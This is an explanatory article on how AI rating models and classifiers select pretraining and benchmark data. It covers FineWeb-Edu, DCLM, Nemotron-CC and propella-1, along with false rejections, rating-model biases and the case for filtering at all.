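# AI models as filters for training and evaluation data

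## How AI models came to choose training and test examples

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Its developers have to choose that text, and later the questions used to test the finished model. For some years they relied on lists of forbidden words, hand-written rules and sources they already trusted. Today they leave many of these choices to other AI models, which score web pages, flag private or dangerous documents, rate example answers and help determine which questions enter a test. A filter model is any AI model whose judgment determines whether an example stays in a dataset.

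Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Post-training uses smaller, more deliberately chosen collections: instructions with good responses, pairs of responses in which one is better, and tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Developers then compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items graded against an answer key. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for one family of models. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data along with the models, which few developers do.

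There is too much of this material for anyone to read. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the open web, and Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion of its documents. A person reading one document a minute without stopping would need about 480,000 years to read them all. Simple rules cut the collection to 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut it to 9.7 billion, which would still take about 18,000 years to read. Olmo 3's pretraining was not large by current standards. It used about 5.9 trillion tokens, while *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a mid-sized model trained on 20.7 trillion.

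Developers discard much of the text they collect for simple reasons, such as its language. *FLUX* (2026) reports that language identification alone removed 81% of the tokens in 10,000 archive files from a 2025 crawl. Developers then judge the quality of what remains and discard more. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran the steps behind one well-known open corpus on a random sample of Common Crawl. A language check and a set of hand-written rules left 13% of the tokens. Deduplication and a quality filter, which is meant to keep text that is useful for training, then removed about five sixths of those, leaving 2.1% of the original tokens.

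### From blocklists to rating models

The first developers of language models avoided the problem of choosing examples by choosing sources. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held recounts that Google trained BERT, a 2018 model, on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3 billion tokens, without filtering. For GPT-2, a year later, OpenAI used web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. This produced about 10 billion tokens and made Reddit users' preferences the standard of quality.

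Larger models needed more text than such sources could supply, so developers turned to Common Crawl and wrote rules for cleaning it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4, a corpus drawn from a single month's crawl. Its rules kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (because programming code uses them), or any word from a public list of obscene terms. A month's crawl yields around 20 terabytes of text, and C4 came to about 750 gigabytes. Rules like these take little computation, and anyone can inspect them. But *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that they depend on a document's surface features and don't measure its value for training.

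Another method of the same period used a small statistical model of Wikipedia to measure how surprising each web page was, and discarded the most surprising ones. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that fluent nonsense scores well on this measure, while computer code, conversation and technical writing score badly. Because the model is based on Wikipedia, the text that remains is mainly Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal third person, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

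OpenAI took the idea of a reference text further with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the company filtered Common Crawl by similarity to collections it considered good. It trained a classifier, a small and fast model that sorts documents into groups. Held explains that the classifier learned to tell pages like those used to train GPT-2 from ordinary web pages, and that the developers kept the ordinary pages it misclassified as good. The crawl shrank from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reports that the classifier discarded about 98.7% of the crawl. That figure matches the reduction in size, so it probably includes duplicates, which OpenAI also removed.

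A classifier of this sort rates text by how closely it resembles a reference collection, but *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" has no settled meaning in pretraining and that a reference collection is unlikely to contain every kind of good text. Once language models could follow written instructions, developers could instead describe what they wanted and ask a model to grade documents against the description.

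An early example is *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), which describes how Microsoft researchers chose Python code for a small programming model. They asked GPT-4 to grade about 100,000 of more than 35 million files for educational value to a student learning basic coding, then trained a classifier to predict GPT-4's grades for the rest. In this kind of filter, the large model is the rating model, and examples are removed if their predicted grade falls below a chosen score, the threshold.

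The arrangement became standard for web text with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus introduced in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). A Llama 3 model scored pages for the corpus by their usefulness in schools. Idahl and colleagues call this arrangement the dominant approach to model-based filtering since 2024. The older design also remained in use, as in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024), which relied on a classifier trained on chosen reference texts.

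Developers use two models to save computing time. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German project in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated 500,000 documents, and small classifiers then scored 500 million. Idahl and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter rating model needs about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for every million documents. At that rate, rating the 9.7 billion web documents of Olmo 3 would take about 100,000 processor-hours. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter rater would need about 1.7 million processor-hours, more than the entire training of the largest Olmo 3 model, which used at most 1,024 processors for 56 days.

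Small language models now need little enough compute that some developers omit the classifier and have a language model judge every document directly. Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours, though they used 3,936 processors. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes fine-tuning models from Alibaba's Qwen series to evaluate every document on measures such as factual accuracy and information density.

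### Keeping what models approve and keeping what they fail

Filter models have since spread from web text to most other places where developers choose examples. Some are harm filters, meant to remove toxic, sexual, private or dangerous text. For Olmo 3, one of Google's Gemma models checked the first page of each PDF for sensitive personal information and a smaller one identified the type of document, so that a bank statement would be removed but a conference paper with its authors' names would be kept. Ettinger and colleagues report that this step removed 4.9% of the PDFs. In post-training, models grade responses against written criteria; *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data based on Orthogonal Rules* (2024) cites one set of 16 criteria. Models also help build and repair benchmarks.

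| Decision | What the model judges | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | How useful or educational a page is | Pages that score above the threshold |
| Removal of harmful text | Whether a document is toxic, sexual, private or dangerous | Documents that the model does not flag |
| Instruction and preference data | How well a response meets written criteria | Highly rated responses, or pairs with a clear winner |
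| Reinforcement learning tasks | How often a model solves the task | Often tasks of middling difficulty |
| Test difficulty | Whether chosen models answer correctly | Questions that they answer wrongly |
| Correction of answer keys | Whether the recorded answer looks right | Questions whose answers survive the check, and corrected ones |

Training filters and difficult benchmarks select examples by opposite rules. A training filter mostly keeps documents that a model scores highly. A document *x* stays when its score *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. A difficult benchmark keeps questions that the chosen models answer differently from the answer key. Building a test this way is called adversarial filtering.

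Makers of new benchmarks look for questions that current models fail, because strong models score too close together on some older tests to be ranked. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues report 96.2% for their best model, up from 49.2% for their previous one, and 95.4% and 96.7% for two Qwen models of similar size. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test of expert knowledge, included only questions that leading models had failed.

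The same weakness in a model therefore has opposite effects on training and test sets. Idahl and colleagues give legal analysis as an example of valuable training text that may get a low educational score. A filter that scores it low leaves less legal analysis in the training data. If models also answer legal questions badly, adversarial filtering puts more legal questions into the test. The two methods also let through different kinds of bad examples. A training filter keeps poor text that the rating model scores highly, whereas adversarial filtering keeps questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

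Neither rule neatly fits reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because neither approval nor failure alone is enough reason to choose a task. Xu and colleagues describe methods that choose tasks by how often the model solves them, and at least one aims for intermediate difficulty.

### Why false rejections are hard to see

A false rejection is a useful or harmless example that a filter discards. One of the best documented cases is the list of obscene terms used to filter C4. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the list and examined what it had removed. They sorted a random 100,000 of the rejected documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, and others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some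 of the other 69% may still be harmful, since a page can be hateful without being sexual, but the list clearly removed many documents that its compilers had no reason to object to. The corpus sizes they report imply that the list removed about 8% of documents and 21% of tokens. The share of tokens is presumably higher because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

They could make this comparison because the rejected text was still available, which it usually is not. Anyone can download an open corpus and read what a filter kept, but developers seldom publish what it discarded, and some do not have it. The datasheet in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of multilingual models, states that "the original raw data was not kept." *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, prints one rejected document for each filter, which shows what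 the filter is meant to remove but not how often it errs.

Even when the discarded text is available, someone has to judge which rejections were mistakes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filters used to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model. Samples of the removed text contained many likely errors, including nontechnical discussions of COVID-19 and a document on drought monitoring. The paper concludes that the false-rejection rate was probably high, but does not measure it on the actual corpus because labelling that much text was too difficult.

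For the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), a team building a cybersecurity model had a leading language model label 1,000 documents as acceptable or not, then compared the labels with its filters' decisions. The comparison showed that the filters were throwing out pages from CVE and MITRE ATT&CK, two standard catalogues of software flaws and attack methods, and the team abandoned most of its hand-written rules. This check is useful and cheap, but it cannot reveal mistakes that the labelling model also makes.

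A further difficulty with quality filters is that an example's usefulness depends on the model being trained. Xu and colleagues define a high-quality example as one that improves the target result for a given model at a given point in its training, so a filter may be wrong to reject a page for one developer but right to reject it for another. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, then measured how well each model predicted other, cleaner text. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the raw text, after many passes over it.

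On this evidence, a large enough model with enough training can benefit from much of what quality filters discard. But for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the unfiltered data might become the better choice only at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about a million times the compute used to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model. Developers with ordinary budgets still have to select their data, and they mostly use models to do it.

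This reliance raises three concerns. The first is that a rating model that scores some subject or way of writing too low may pass that bias to a classifier, which applies it to billions of pages, and the new model then learns less from that kind of material. The second is that models from different developers may come to share the same gaps and errors if many developers reuse the same filtered data. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model with a fully auditable training run, took most of its web text from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and relied on the filters of those releases "rather than re-filtering." The third is circular evaluation, in which a model takes a test that related models helped to select, correct or grade, so its score partly reflects that relationship.

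## From a model's ratings to a filtered training corpus

Readers can easily trace how a rating model's scores led to the finished FineWeb-Edu corpus, because its developers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published the rating prompt, the ratings and the classifier.

### Rating pages for educational value

The developers started from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that they had extracted from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl using rules and deduplication. They randomly sampled 460,000 pages from one snapshot and had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score each page for educational value from 0 to 5.

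*The FineWeb Datasets* includes the prompt, which builds the score one point at a time. A page scores 1 if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and 2 if it has more relevant material but is superficial or disorganised. It scores 3 if it suits educational use and introduces ideas from school curricula, as a basic tutorial might. A page that scores 4 resembles a textbook chapter, with a clear style and a level no higher than grade school, and one that scores 5 is perfectly suited to teaching at that level. The developers set the level low so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. Advanced text can still score 3, because the prompt allows concepts too complex for grade school at that score.

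The developers then trained a classifier to predict these scores. They used Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, a model with about 110 million parameters that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They left this model unchanged and fitted a linear regression to predict a page's score from its embedding. If *e*(*x*) is the embedding of page *x*, the predicted score is *s*(*x*) = *w* · *e*(*x*) + *b*, and fitting finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring *s*(*x*) close to Llama's ratings. They fitted the regression on 410,000 of the rated pages and held back the other 50,000 as a check.

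On the held-back pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% in deciding whether a page scores 3 or more. F1 combines two rates: the share of the classifier's selections that Llama also scored at 3 or more, and the share of all pages Llama scored at 3 or more that the classifier selected. If both rates were 82%, the classifier would miss 18 of every 100 pages that Llama scored at 3 or more, and 18 of every 100 pages it selected would be pages that Llama scored below 3. Because F1 is calculated against Llama's ratings, it measures how well the classifier copies Llama, not how often Llama misjudged a page.

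Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. The developers rounded each predicted score to a whole number and kept pages with 3 or more, so a page with a predicted score of 2.6 passes. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a version with a threshold of 2 has 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many.

To measure the effect of filtering, the developers trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, accuracy rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance grew by about half. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. Llama's ratings determined the approximate order of the pages, but the developers also used benchmark scores to choose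 the threshold. Of the values they tried, 3 gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and others such as HellaSwag, which tests everyday sentence completion.

### What a filter gains and loses

Higher benchmark scores do not show how much useful text a filter has discarded. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) require the kept text to be much better on average than the original corpus, and the discarded text to be much worse. They include the second condition because a filter that kept only one excellent page would otherwise count as a success.

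A filter can meet both conditions and still discard many useful documents. Suppose that 100,000 of 1,000,000 documents are useful, and that a filter keeps 70% of these and 5% of the rest. It would discard 30,000 useful documents.

| | Useful | Not useful | Total | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| Kept | 70,000 | 45,000 | 115,000 | 61% |
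| Discarded | 30,000 | 855,000 | 885,000 | 3.4% |

The proportion of useful documents is six times as high in the kept text as in the original, and only a third as high in the discarded text. Yet the filter has discarded 30,000 useful documents, which is 30% of all the useful ones. Someone who read 100 discarded documents at random would find about three useful ones and might conclude that the filter seldom makes mistakes.

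The outcome also depends on how much of the corpus is useful. If only 2% of the documents were useful, the same filter would keep 14,000 useful ones and 49,000 others, and the useful share of the kept text would drop to 22%. A developer who tests a filter on one crawl therefore cannot assume it will produce equally good text from another.

### Other standards of quality

DCLM filtered web pages with fastText, a simple classifier, rather than with ratings from a language model. The classifier used words and pairs of adjacent words as features and was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages. The other half, used as examples of good text, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*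 (2026) notes that the ELI5 answers were those with the most votes from users, and that OpenHermes is synthetic, meaning that language models produced the text. Model output therefore helps define good text in DCLM too, though there is no rating prompt to inspect.

The choice of good examples greatly affected the results. *DataComp-LM* compares filters by training 7-billion-parameter models on the 10% of documents each filter rated highest, then averaging each model's results over 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Using OpenHermes and ELI5 as the good examples gave a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for a mixture resembling GPT-3's reference texts and 35.7 for Wikipedia alone. Keeping the top 20% of documents lowered the OpenHermes and ELI5 score to 38.7.

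In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi extended this kind of filter to 20 languages. In their experiments they kept 10% of the documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, because they wanted about 70 billion tokens in each language. A threshold set this way depends on how much text a developer needs and how much is available, so a page that passes in a language with little text might fail in one with plenty.

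Researchers at Nvidia wanted more text than either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM could supply. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the filters used for both datasets remove around 90% of the data, and that about 80% of what remains is near-duplicates. It estimates that FineWeb-Edu has about 0.2 trillion unique tokens and DCLM about 1 trillion, whereas Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens.

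Su and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers select very different documents. On one Common Crawl snapshot, at least one of the classifiers rated 11.4 million documents as high quality, but both did so for only 10.1% of them. The DCLM classifier selected just 22% of the documents that the FineWeb-Edu classifier selected. The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter models on each classifier's selections from 13 snapshots, and the models averaged 59.0% and 58.4% across ten tests. Since two largely different selections worked about equally well, rejection by one of these filters is weak evidence that a document is useless.

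The same experiments suggest that the classifier explains only part of the difference between finished corpora. A model trained on the published FineWeb-Edu corpus scored 42.9% on MMLU, and one trained on DCLM scored 53.4%. When Su and colleagues ran both classifiers on the same snapshots, the scores were 55.4% and 56.0%. Text extraction, deduplication and the amount of repetition probably account for much of the original gap.

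Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers. One is DCLM's. The other two imitate educational ratings that Mistral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B gave to the same 460,000 pages that Llama had rated for FineWeb-Edu. Su and colleagues left out the FineWeb-Edu classifier itself for licensing reasons, because it had learned from Llama 3's ratings. Each of the three classifiers ranks all the documents and divides them into 20 groups of roughly equal size, numbered 0 to 19. A document's final score is the highest of its three group numbers:

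*b*(*x*) = max(*b*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), *b*<sub>2</sub>(*x*), *b*<sub>3</sub>(*x*))

A document therefore needs a high score from only one classifier. Suppose that the developer in the invented example adds a second filter with the same rates, and that the two filters make independent errors. Together they would keep 91% of the useful documents and 9.75% of the rest. The developer would lose 9,000 useful documents instead of 30,000, but the useful share of the kept text would fall from 61% to 51%. If the filters tended to make the same mistakes, the second would recover fewer useful documents. In Nemotron-CC, the three classifiers together labelled 25% of the text high quality, compared with between 9% and 14% for each alone, and the trained model's average score was 59.4%.

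Su and colleagues continued training a partly trained model on text from each of the 20 groups, then merged the groups into five quality levels according to the benchmark results. They kept the lowest level and had a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite it in the style of Wikipedia. This raised the average score of models trained on a mixture containing that text from 52.5% to 54.0%. They did not check whether the rewritten text was factually accurate.

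All of these filters give each document a single number, but propella-1, a rating model by Idahl and colleagues, gives each one 18 labels, covering traits such as writing quality, depth of reasoning, commercial bias and personal information. A developer can then select documents with deep reasoning, little marketing and no personal details. To create propella-1, Idahl and colleagues had several leading language models label documents using a rubric of about 8,000 words, then trained small Qwen models to produce the same labels.

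Idahl and colleagues used their labeling model to examine 10,000 documents from each quality level of Nemotron-CC. Documents at higher levels were better written and denser in information on average, but even the highest level contained incomplete documents and some that were mostly marketing. The researchers had not yet tested whether selecting text by these labels produces better models. They checked the labels by measuring agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, and they acknowledge that the models may share errors that only human reviewers would notice.

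| Pipeline | Source of the standard | What scores the documents | How documents are selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3's ratings of educational value | Linear regression on embeddings | Predicted score of 3 or more |
| DCLM | OpenHermes answers and popular ELI5 posts | fastText classifier | Top 10% |
| Nemotron-CC | Ratings by two models, plus DCLM's reference texts | Three classifiers, highest score counts | Five quality levels, with the lowest rewritten |
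| propella-1 | Labels from several leading models | A small language model | Any combination of 18 labels |

### What a reference-set classifier measures

It is natural to assume that a classifier like DCLM's finds the web pages that most resemble its reference texts. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. Let *p*<sub>HQ</sub>(*x*) be the probability of document *x* in the reference set, where HQ stands for high quality, and let *p*<sub>LQ</sub>(*x*) be its probability in the unfiltered corpus. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of documents from each gives *x* the score

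*s*(*x*) = *p*<sub>HQ</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>HQ</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>LQ</sub>(*x*)) = *r*(*x*) / (1 + *r*(*x*)), where *r*(*x*) = *p*<sub>HQ</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>LQ</sub>(*x*).

The score rises whenever the likelihood ratio *r*(*x*) rises, so both rank documents in the same order. A document can have a high ratio because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in ordinary web text. Suppose page A has a probability of 8 in a billion in both collections, while page B has 2 in a billion in the reference set and 0.5 in a billion on the web. The ratio is 1 for page A and 4 for page B, which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.8. The filter ranks page B higher, although page A is four times as probable in the reference set.

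If the filter keeps documents with *r*(*x*) ≥ τ, the kept text has the distribution *w*(*x*)*p*<sub>HQ</sub>(*x*), where the weight *w*(*x*) is proportional to 1/*r*(*x*) at or above the threshold and zero below it. The filter thus gives no weight to reference texts that look too much like ordinary web text. This derivation applies to classifiers that separate reference texts from web text, so it does not directly describe FineWeb-Edu, whose regression predicts ratings.

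Nait Saada and colleagues tested the idea on models with 350 million parameters, trained on selections from a large web corpus. As they kept smaller fractions of the corpus, accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose, although with a mathematical reference set it fell again at the strictest setting. They also measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on the reference set itself. For every reference set except the ARC questions, the loss fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

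To find out why, they divided one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top-scoring tenth and sharply worsened prediction of the lowest-scoring tenth. The top tenth was also closer in content to the ARC questions, which explains how accuracy could rise while the average loss got worse. They compared this filtering with a method designed to match the whole reference distribution. With OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers, as the reference set, models trained on data selected by the second method predicted the reference texts better but had lower benchmark accuracy.

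They also argue that filtered web text can be better for training than the reference set used to filter it. Since real reference sets are too small for pretraining, they built a large one by taking the top 20% of the web corpus under an initial filter. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set as the reference for another round of filtering, and a model trained on the top 1% from that round reached 53.8%. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because stricter selections usually did better in their other experiments too, and the large reference set was only loosely filtered web text.

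Last, they tested whether a quality classifier ranks documents by how clean they are. They reasoned that if one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on it might learn so much more easily that it predicts even the dirtier data better than a model trained on that dirtier data. They observed this pattern when they made text dirtier by shuffling its words, but found no such consistent order among documents sorted by a quality classifier. Models trained on documents with middling scores did better on both the bottom 30% and the top 5% than models trained on those groups. A high score from such a classifier therefore indicates text that helps with certain benchmarks, and it can also reflect irrelevant features such as length.

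### Whether filtering is needed at all

Filtering raises the average value of each token but leaves fewer tokens. It helps most when a developer has only enough computing power to train on part of the available text. With enough to train on all of it, a developer who filters has to repeat the same pages, and the model learns less from each repetition. Mohri and colleagues tested this case with a pool of 670 million tokens, and models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered pool.

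The five filtered versions that they compared with the pool were:

- pages that a classifier identified as English (28.2% of tokens)
- pages without much repeated text (45.3%)
- pages with at least two common English words such as "the" or "with" (50.4%)
- the full set of rules behind RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus (13%)
- the full DCLM pipeline (2.1%).

The researchers measured loss on three other collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts. Training on the unfiltered pool eventually gave lower loss than training on filtered data, even on FineWeb-Edu, which a quality filter had selected. This is surprising because more than 70% of the pool had failed the English filter, and all three test collections were in English.

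The DCLM version contained only about 14 million tokens, so it might have done worse because it was so small. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM tokens, and the unfiltered pool still did better with large enough models and enough training. They also added deliberately bad text to the pool. Documents with their words in random order hurt the smallest model, but most of the mixtures containing them eventually helped a 330-million-parameter model. The shuffled documents still showed which words tend to occur together, so a large model could learn something from them.

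These results concern prediction. On three question-answering benchmarks, Mohri and colleagues saw roughly the same trends, but with much more noise. They expect confidently false text to do real damage, because a model trained often on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. Their analysis implies that a filter helps with a given question if it removes a larger share of the misleading text than of the correct text. A very strict filter can fail this test by removing nearly everything on a rare subject. In a small check of four MMLU subjects, pages that GPT-5 mini classified as supporting the right answer outnumbered those it classified as contradicting it by more than ten to one.

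Mohri and colleagues arrived at their estimate of about 10<sup>30</sup> operations for the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens by repeating the comparison with larger pools. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token pool before unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, about three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten over a pool of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. The researchers fitted curves to these crossing points, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes over the data, and got similar answers. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 1/2,000 of their estimate, and cite a forecast that such runs will reach 10<sup>29</sup> by 2030.

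The estimate extrapolates a long way, because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested. It also covers only RefinedWeb, whose filters are mostly hand-written rules. The experiments give no estimate of when, at that scale, unfiltered text would overtake text selected by a model-based filter such as DCLM's. All the models were standard dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token, and none went through post-training. The pool dates from before 2023, when the web held much less AI-generated text.

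### What developers disclose about their filters

The corpora described above are unusually well documented. Hugging Face released Llama's ratings along with the classifier, and the DCLM team released its full unfiltered pool of text, so anyone can apply a different filter to it. Nvidia released its two new classifiers and published Nemotron-CC divided by quality level. Idahl and colleagues could therefore examine documents at the lower levels, which most pipelines would have discarded.

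Developers of open models often rely on this documentation. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), on an open multilingual model, lists FineWeb-Edu among its sources and attributes the selection to "a custom designed classifier". In such cases, as with OPEN-1B, a reader can trace the filter back to its prompt or reference texts if the original corpus is still available. The JoyAI-LLM Flash report describes the developer's own filter, naming the model family and some of the criteria.

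Much less is known about models with unpublished training data. *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that Meta and Microsoft used classifiers for educational content when they built the training sets for Llama 3 and Phi-3, but neither company released the data. In 2024, *DataComp-LM* found that the documentation for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models offered at most a coarse description of their training data. Such a description may reveal that a developer used a quality filter, but an outsider would also need the prompt or reference texts, the threshold and a sample of the discarded pages to estimate which documents the filter wrongly rejected.

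## How a rating model's errors and preferences pass into the data

An error in a rating model's scores passes through the classifier, the threshold and the corpus before it reaches a new model, and can shrink or grow along the way. *MIRA* (2026), which describes a way of selecting training data for programming models, warns that if its rating model undervalues certain programming styles, languages or communities, the scorer built from it may repeat the bias at scale.

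### Errors from the rating model and from the classifier

Let *q*(*x*) be the score that careful human raters would agree on for page *x*, *m*(*x*) the rating model's score and *s*(*x*) the classifier's. The total error then has two parts:

*s*(*x*) − *q*(*x*) = [*m*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)] + [*s*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)]

The first bracket is the rating model's error, and the second is the error the classifier adds. FineWeb-Edu's F1 score of 82% measures only the second.

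A rating model's random errors matter less than its consistent ones. If Llama gives similar pages a 2 or a 3 more or less at random, the differences mostly cancel out when developers fit a regression to 410,000 ratings. But if Llama always rates recipes a point too low, the regression will too, as long as the embeddings distinguish recipes from other pages.

The classifier can also make consistent mistakes of its own, because it works from less information than the rating model. The embedding model behind FineWeb-Edu's classifier takes in at most 512 tokens at a time, so a longer page's score depends only on the beginning of the page unless a developer splits it up.

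### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Changing a page's style while keeping its content can show what a classifier responds to. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, did this with 100,000 random documents from FineWeb. They had a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two classifiers Nvidia trained for Nemotron-CC. All three use the same embedding model but learned from different models' ratings.

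| Classifier | Rating model | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly pass at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | Mistral 8x22B | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | Nemotron-340B | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column gives the share of rewritten documents that passed a threshold of 3 although the originals had scored 2 or less. These percentages come from the paper's main text. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, and the paper's only table of results lists mean scores, so it cannot show which figure is correct. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. At a threshold of 4, rewriting still got about 1% of the documents past the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

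In one of the printed examples, a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea originally scored 0.52. The rewritten version, containing the words "a user recently prepared a cup of tea", scored 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would put it in FineWeb-Edu. The score for a post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score for a lesson plan on binary code, originally 4.17, hardly changed.

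A higher score after rewriting is sometimes justified. The rating prompt penalises disorganised and incoherent writing, so a tidier page should score somewhat higher. Su and colleagues also found that rewriting the worst pages of Nemotron-CC in this style improved the models trained on them. But the tea review's score rose by more than two points, even though a schoolchild would learn no more from the rewritten version than from the original.

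It is also unclear whether the classifiers respond to Wikipedia's style in particular or to text written by a language model, since Qwen wrote every new version and the researchers tried no other style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the second. It reanalyses experiments in which five models and a group of people chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. The analysis detected no extra preference among the models for their own writing.

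Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also used an Nvidia classifier to sort FineWeb into 26 subject domains, and drew 20,000 documents from each. In every domain, the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the rewritten versions higher average scores than the originals. Average scores also differed greatly between domains, with science among the highest, so filtering at a threshold of 3 or 4 over-represents some subjects. An educational filter is partly meant to do this, but it is a disadvantage for a developer whose model will work mainly in a low-scoring subject.

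### How human ratings differ from Llama's

To test whether the classifiers' faults came from the rating model, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students on a master's course in language processing to rate 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu prompt. Three students rated each document. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the model that had rated pages for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers conclude that many of the faults come from the language model's ratings.

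The figure of 0.77 comes from a selected sample and does not describe the web as a whole. The sample was drawn from the documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, and was balanced so that each of Llama's scores was about equally common. High scores are rare on ordinary web pages, so a sample like this contains unusually many pages that Llama overrated by chance. A second rater would tend to score those pages lower even if neither rater were biased.

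A constant gap would also do little harm. If Llama rated every page 0.77 points too high, the pages would stay in the same order and a developer could raise the threshold to compensate. The gap does harm when it is larger for some kinds of page than for others, but the study reports only the average. Ratings that are too high also let poor pages in, but they do not directly cause false rejections, which require a rating that is too low relative to other pages.

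### Length and language

Classifiers trained on reference texts don't use a rating model, but they can pick up irrelevant features of the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca, whose documents are shorter than the web pages in the study's corpus, learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. A classifier trained on another reference set, KnowledgePile, did not.

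They tried to remove the bias by changing which OpenOrca documents they used for training, but it persisted. According to the caption of their results, it disappeared only when they also chose shorter web pages as the negative examples, so that length no longer separated the two groups. A developer could make the same comparison for any easily measured feature.

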